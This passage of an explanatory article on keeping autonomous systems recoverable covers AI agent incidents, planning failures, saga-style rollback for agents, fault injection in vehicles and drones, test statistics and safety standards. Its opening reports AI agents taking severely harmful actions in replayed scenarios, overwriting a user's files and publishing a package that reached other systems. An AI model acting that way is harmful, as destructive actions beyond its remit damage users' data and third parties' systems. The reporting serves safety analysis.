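Anthropic believes that isolating the test machines from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. A working abort command would also have helped. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task once it could no longer reach its target, but a configuration mistake had disabled the command. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended.

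In further replays, Anthropic offered the internal research model a command that would end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the replays started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time. An exit may therefore work best if the agent has it from the start.

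These replays cover only parts of a few runs, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. The evaluation organization METR has agreed to investigate independently. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

### Plans that fail without an error message

The commands that overwrote Gupta's files presumably ran without an error. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often language models write plans that fail without raising an error. It tested them on cooking in a simulated kitchen, so the rates may not apply to software agents, but the kinds of failure do.

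Six models each wrote detailed plans for 100 cooking tasks. A program carried out the plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and recorded two main kinds of failure. An *immediate* failure occurs when a step doesn't meet an action's requirements, such as chopping without holding a knife. A *latent* failure produces no error and shows up only later, such as forgetting the baking powder in a cake. Some latent failures are irreversible. If a cook slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the unwashed board for salad, each step works, but nothing can make the salad safe.

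At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors. Between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure, and between 20% and 45% contained an irreversible one. Lu and colleagues state that most plans with latent failures had irreversible consequences. The share was about 71% across all six models, but only 43% for GPT-5.4.

They then compared ways of improving GPT-5.4's plans. The table gives the average number of failures per plan.

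| Method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible (part of latent) | Plans without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Act step by step with feedback (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Review the finished plan once | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Predict the effects of each action first | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

Feedback after each step almost eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures rose by 78%. Error messages didn't reveal latent failures to the model, and the extra actions it took to fix other problems could cause more of them. An agent that relies on error messages can therefore appear to be doing well while it moves further from a state it could restore.

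In the best method, the model predicted how each action would change the kitchen, looked for hazards and revised the action if necessary. When the model only tracked the state, latent failures stayed at 1.13 per plan. Checking for hazards without tracking the state cut them to 0.55. The full method removed about 93% of GPT-5.4's reversible latent failures but only 45% of its irreversible ones. It helped weaker models much less, and every plan from Llama 3.3 70B still contained at least one error. That limitation is unsurprising, because the model was checking its plans against its own understanding of the kitchen.

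### Automatic compensation

When an agent abandons a job halfway, someone must undo the finished steps. In business software the usual method is the *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. It divides a long job into short transactions, each with a compensating operation that offsets it. Programmers normally write the recovery code in advance, which is difficult if an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

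Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, works from a log of what the agent did.

1. A component between the agent and its tools records every call, with its inputs and result.
2. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault seems temporary, then asks a language model to find an alternative.
3. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed call. To cancel a flight, for example, it uses the confirmation number from the booking.
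4. RAC adds a report of the recovery to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

RAC works backwards, undoing each action before the actions it depended on. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, or tool makers can include this in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to infer which tool to use.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on customer-service and scheduling tasks, including three problems with failures the instructions did not mention. In the hardest, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. The table shows successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

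| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Third booking always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

With the weaker model, RAC did best. With GPT-5.4, an agent given written recovery instructions matched RAC on these problems, and no method solved the booking problem. With three runs per problem, small differences mean little. On the booking problem with the weaker model, RAC averaged 15 compensations when two would have been enough, perhaps because the agent kept rebooking after each rollback.

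*SagaLLM* (2025) also uses compensating transactions, based on a record of each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, but it plans the whole job in advance. Perera and colleagues had to modify its published code to make it run, so their results may not represent the original fairly. On the permanent-breakdown problem, after they removed the system's limits, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping without a solution.

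RAC's most serious weakness is that it assumes a tool with no known compensation has no side effects, so it treats irreversible actions as harmless. Perera and colleagues point out that refusing every such tool would block ordinary operations such as printing text. A designer could instead list the harmless tools and require a person's approval for any other tool that has no compensation.

RAC also undoes the whole job even if only part of it has gone wrong. If a compensating action fails, the published algorithm stops the rollback and reports the error to the user. RAC also runs only when something triggers it. Developers can add checks for mistakes that produce no error message, but a latent failure that no check anticipates will go unnoticed.

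Reordering actions can reduce the need for compensation. Suppose two bookings always succeed, a third fails one time in five, and each cancellation costs $50. Making the uncertain booking last costs an average of $20 in cancellation fees, and making it first avoids these fees. For the same reason, an agent should, where the task allows, leave irreversible actions until the steps most likely to fail have succeeded.

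### Where the analogy breaks down

The car's designer can calculate a stopping distance from its speed and brakes, but there is seldom an equivalent formula for the effect of a command, which may depend on many files, programs and permissions. Even Lu and colleagues' simplified kitchen allows about 46,800 interactions. Nobody can realistically compute the set of recoverable states for a working computer, so designers have to limit what the agent can reach and rely on mechanisms, such as snapshots, that work for many different mistakes.

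Margins, which absorb small errors in distance, don't transfer well to software agents either. A folder name with one wrong letter can refer to a completely different folder, so a small error in a name can do as much damage as a large one.

Another difference is that people and other programs react to what an agent has done. The package that Mythos 5 published was public for only about an hour, but removing it could not undo its effects on the 15 systems that had already run it. Vanlightly gives the example of corrupted data triggering further errors in other systems.

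Even a perfect backup gets harder to use as others keep adding data. Suppose an online shop takes ten orders a minute, its last snapshot was at 9:00, and an agent damages the price list at 9:40. Restoring the whole database at 9:50 would erase 500 orders, and by 11:00 it would erase 1,200. To keep those orders, the shop would have to save them separately or repair only the price list. It would also have to decide what to do about customers who had already paid the wrong price.

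## Testing whether the system really stays recoverable

An online shop finds out whether its snapshot works by restoring it, and a car maker finds out whether an emergency stop works by having a car perform one. An assessor judging whether a system is recoverable may instead receive a proof or a long record without accidents. A proof fails if its assumptions are false, and a record may be clean only because no fault has yet tested the system's ability to recover. The assessor therefore needs to test each assumption, then test the system with real or simulated faults.

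### A test for each assumption

| Assumption | Test | Reason to reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The estimation error stays within its bound | Compare the estimate with an independent reference, such as surveyed positions, in the worst conditions the claim covers | An error exceeds the bound and the monitor misses it |
| Disturbances stay within their bound | Start from a known true state, apply an action and compare the result with the model's prediction | The gap exceeds the bound, for example on the steepest permitted road |
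| The monitor responds within the allowed delay | Inject a fault and time the interval from the first excessive error to the first movement of the brakes or motors | The longest delay exceeds the one used to compute the recoverable set |
| A fallback is always available | Interrupt the task at many moments and carry out the stored fallback | At any of these moments, the fallback is missing or fails |
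| The fallback does not need the failed part | Disconnect each sensor, power supply and computer, alone and in likely combinations, then trigger the fallback | The fallback stops or leaves its planned path |

The delay test should run until the brakes act, because an alarm can be delayed in a queue. Testers should also use different faults from the ones used to calibrate the alarm.

To test independence, an engineer has to know what the fallback depends on. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) represent driving software as a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread. They use the graph to decide which outputs of unverified machine-learning software a safety layer may use. For example, a safety layer that checks for obstacles may use the lane detector's output, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. However, their definition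 of independence allows both functions to read the same sensor, so an assessor worried about sensor faults has to trace the arrows back to the hardware and look for anything the main system and the fallback share.

A summary of a guarantee may also leave out its conditions. The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* includes a laser-based detector that is proven to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Testers should use obstacles slightly taller than this limit to check the proof, and slightly shorter ones to see what happens when the proof no longer applies.

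### A procedure for injecting faults

*Fault injection* means causing faults deliberately and observing how the system responds. A test of recoverability could follow these steps:

1. Choose the faults, including mild ones that the monitor may miss.
2. Run the task without a fault and record the true state. At each step, calculate how many fallbacks would still work and how much room each would leave.
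3. Repeat the run and inject a fault when the fewest fallbacks remain, or when the last one has the least room.
4. Let the system respond without help. Continue until it has stayed in its recovery set for a fixed time, even if the fault ends sooner.
5. Use the true state, not the system's estimate, to judge whether it entered the failure set and where it ended up.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort faults in cameras, laser scanners and radar by cause in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination. Their free toolkit has 94 routines for adding faults to sensor data, with four levels of severity. They note that public data sets on difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather, so tests based on those alone would miss problems such as a misaligned camera. Their examples alter recorded data, which is enough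 to test a monitor. But a recorded scene doesn't change when the car brakes, so testing the fallback requires a simulator or a real vehicle.

Recording the state before the fault also helps to explain a failure. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system that only reacts to faults will fail if the fault occurs when failure is already inevitable. In that case, the planner caused the failure by putting the system in that state. If the system could still have recovered, the cause was a late alarm or a fallback that didn't work.

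### How much the timing matters

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They measured safety as the distance to the nearest object minus the car's stopping distance, much like the value function for the car near the crest. In one simulated example, a car on a highway at 33.5 m/s had 20 m to spare until another driver changed lanes in front of it and cut this to 2 m. A fault that opened the throttle at that moment caused a crash that even full braking could not prevent.

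Researchers injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a safety hazard. They then used a statistical model of the software to search a list of 98,400 possible faults. In less than four hours, the search selected 561, of which 460 caused hazards when injected. Those 460 occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes.

This comparison probably overstates the value of good timing. If the random tests had drawn evenly from the same list, they should have hit about 23 of the 460 hazardous faults. So many of the random tests must have used milder faults, and the paper mentions single-bit errors, most of which had no effect on the car.

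*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) found a smaller difference. Faults triggered in chosen situations led to a hazard 35.8% of the time, compared with 29.0% for faults triggered at random times. But the random faults produced more hazards in total, 1,634 against 1,316, because sometimes the chosen situation never arose and the test injected no fault, so testers need to steer each run into the situation they want to test.

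A change of operating mode, such as from take-off to cruising, is another good moment to inject a sensor failure. *Avis* (2021) used these modes to time failures in two widely used drone controllers, ArduPilot and PX4. It found unsafe conditions 2.4 times as efficiently as the Bayesian method and uncovered ten unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed. When the researchers put five known bugs back into the software, *Avis* found all five and the Bayesian method found none. An assessor should therefore use more than one way of choosing the moment.

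### Three studies with different measures of harm

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. They altered the list of objects that the perception software passed to the controller in 9,661 of the simulations. These errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision, from a baseline of about 1%. Missing an object multiplied the odds by 5.2, a blind region by 4.9, and delayed information by 1.8.

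Gradually shifting objects in a straight line had no statistically significant effect on collisions but reduced the smallest distance to other cars, which a count of collisions alone would have missed. The method works with any sensor because it bypasses the perception software, but for the same reason it can't show whether that software would have caught the original fault. The controller in these tests only timed its crossing to fit gaps in traffic, so the study ranks errors by the harm they do and does not test a fallback.

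*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, in which the driving software runs on a real onboard computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data. When the system lost 10% of its camera frames, it succeeded in 94% of runs following another vehicle and 89% of sharp turns, but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. With 1% of frames lost, all three rates were at least 97%. Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such tests. Its overtaking tests gave a success rate of 62% instead of 55%, so an assessor relying on them would have overestimated the system's reliability in the hardest manoeuvre.

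*A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, by Khan, Ivaki and Madeira, simulated 840 flights with faults in the sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, and ten flights without faults. The drones used PX4, which includes a failsafe. The shares below combine the study's failure rates with its breakdown of failed missions.

| Duration of fault | Mission completed | Crashed | Failsafe activated |
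|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| 5 s | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| 10 s | 11% | 62% | 27% |
| 30 s | 10% | 30% | 59% |

The longest faults ended the most missions but caused only about half as many crashes as shorter ones. A 30 s fault starts the same way as a 10 s fault, so many of the extra crashes after shorter faults probably happened once the sensors were working again. The drone may already have been out of control by then, with no remaining sensor fault to trigger the failsafe, which takes at least 1.9 s to activate.

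The study has several limits as a test of recovery. Every fault began 90 s after take-off, regardless of how much room the drone had. The researchers assumed that each fault also affected all the backup sensors, which is a good test of a shared failure but too harsh for a drone whose sensors fail separately. They calculated the distance flown from the drone's own position estimate, which the faults could corrupt. They report how often the failsafe activated, but not how many of those drones then landed safely. Their discussion gives 62.5% as the share of failed missions in which the failsafe activated, but in their tables that is roughly the share of failed missions that ended in a crash.

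### Four figures to read together

An assessor should ask for the rates of failure, intervention, task completion and refused safe actions, all from the same runs. The invented results below show why.

| System | Collisions | Interventions per run | Tasks completed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| No safety filter | 8% | 0 | 92% | 0% |
| Overcautious filter | 0.1% | 40 | 55% | 35% |
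| Better filter | 0.1% | 3 | 91% | 5% |

The system that never moves has the best collision rate, the one without a filter has the best completion rate, and neither ever needs an intervention. The two filters differ only in the last three columns, so they would look equally good in a report that gave only collisions. Real results can be almost as one-sided. The simulated robot that located itself by its distance from an antenna was nearly always safe but rarely reached its goal.

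Safe actions that the system refused are the hardest to count, because nobody sees what would have happened if it had taken them. In a simulator, testers can return to the moment of refusal, carry out the action and then start the fallback. If the system recovers under the worst disturbances that the recoverability claim allows, the refusal was unnecessary.

The same technique can measure recoverability directly. At regular intervals, testers copy the true state, add the hazards and faults that the claim covers, and run the fallback from each copy. When the car with the misted lens crosses an empty crest at 11 m/s, all four figures look perfect for that run, but the fallback fails in copies where testers have added a stationary vehicle behind the crest.

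### What a clean record proves

If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 2,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.15%, or one run in 670. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 similar runs a day would have about 15 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

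If one of the 2,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.24%. Even after engineers fix the cause, testers can't drop the failed run from the count. They have to start a new count for the new version.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose testers run the system 100 times on each of 20 roads, varying the sensor noise. If the outcome depends mainly on the road, the 2,000 runs provide little more evidence than 20, and the bound is closer to 14%. Random sampling can also miss rare dangerous scenes. If 68 scenes in 7,200 are critical, as in the study by Jha and colleagues, a random sample of 100 scenes has a 39% chance of including none of them.

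The bound covers only the faults and conditions in the tests. Within those limits, fault injection is far more efficient than ordinary driving. Suppose a camera freezes once in 10,000 hours, and a car recovers in all 2,000 tests with a frozen camera. If the tests are at least as demanding as normal driving, frozen cameras cause at most one failure in about 6.7 million hours, with 95% confidence. Showing the same bound by driving alone would take about 20 million hours without such a failure. Neither result covers other camera faults, such as a lens that slowly mists over.

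Tests that inject faults at the most dangerous moments are good for finding weaknesses, but their failure rate does not represent normal use. An assessor who needs the failure rate in normal use should ask for a separate set of runs with faults at random times.

### What the standards require

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the active edition of the standard on run-time assurance for aircraft. Run-time assurance keeps a complex function safe by monitoring it in operation. The standard describes an arrangement like the Simplex architecture, with a safety monitor and a trusted backup called a recovery function. Developers derive requirements from the standard, add them to the specification of the larger system, and verify and validate them.

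*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, uses a draft of this edition to explain the thinking behind it. At every operating point, the system needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep it safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation at that point. The monitor and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the task they protect would otherwise require. They may use unverified data only after a trusted component has checked it. These rules closely match the tests for an available and independent fallback.

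According to ASTM, the approach lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But a new planner may operate closer to the edge of the recoverable set, so the old test statistics may no longer apply even if the approval is still valid.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system's specification or performance is inadequate, even if nothing has broken. The Cruise crash was largely of this kind. The standard gives a general framework for the safety argument and guidance on design and testing, including how to evaluate the remaining risk, recommend release and monitor vehicles in operation. ISO 26262 covers broken parts, as Possenti and colleagues explain, so a safety claim about both a broken camera and a camera blinded by fog needs both standards. The 2022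 edition of ISO 21448 is still current. Its replacement, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was a working draft in July 2026.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third and current edition of UL 4600, requires a safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL says the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. It describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and expects developers to add hazards missing from the standard's lists. Meeting the standard therefore doesn't prove that a system is recoverable. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US consumer safety regulator, CPSC, the standard's committee met in April 2026 to discuss proposals that included an example safety case.

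UL 4600 also covers the infrastructure and services that a vehicle's safety relies on, so a robotaxi's safety case should deal with overloads like the one during San Francisco's power cut.
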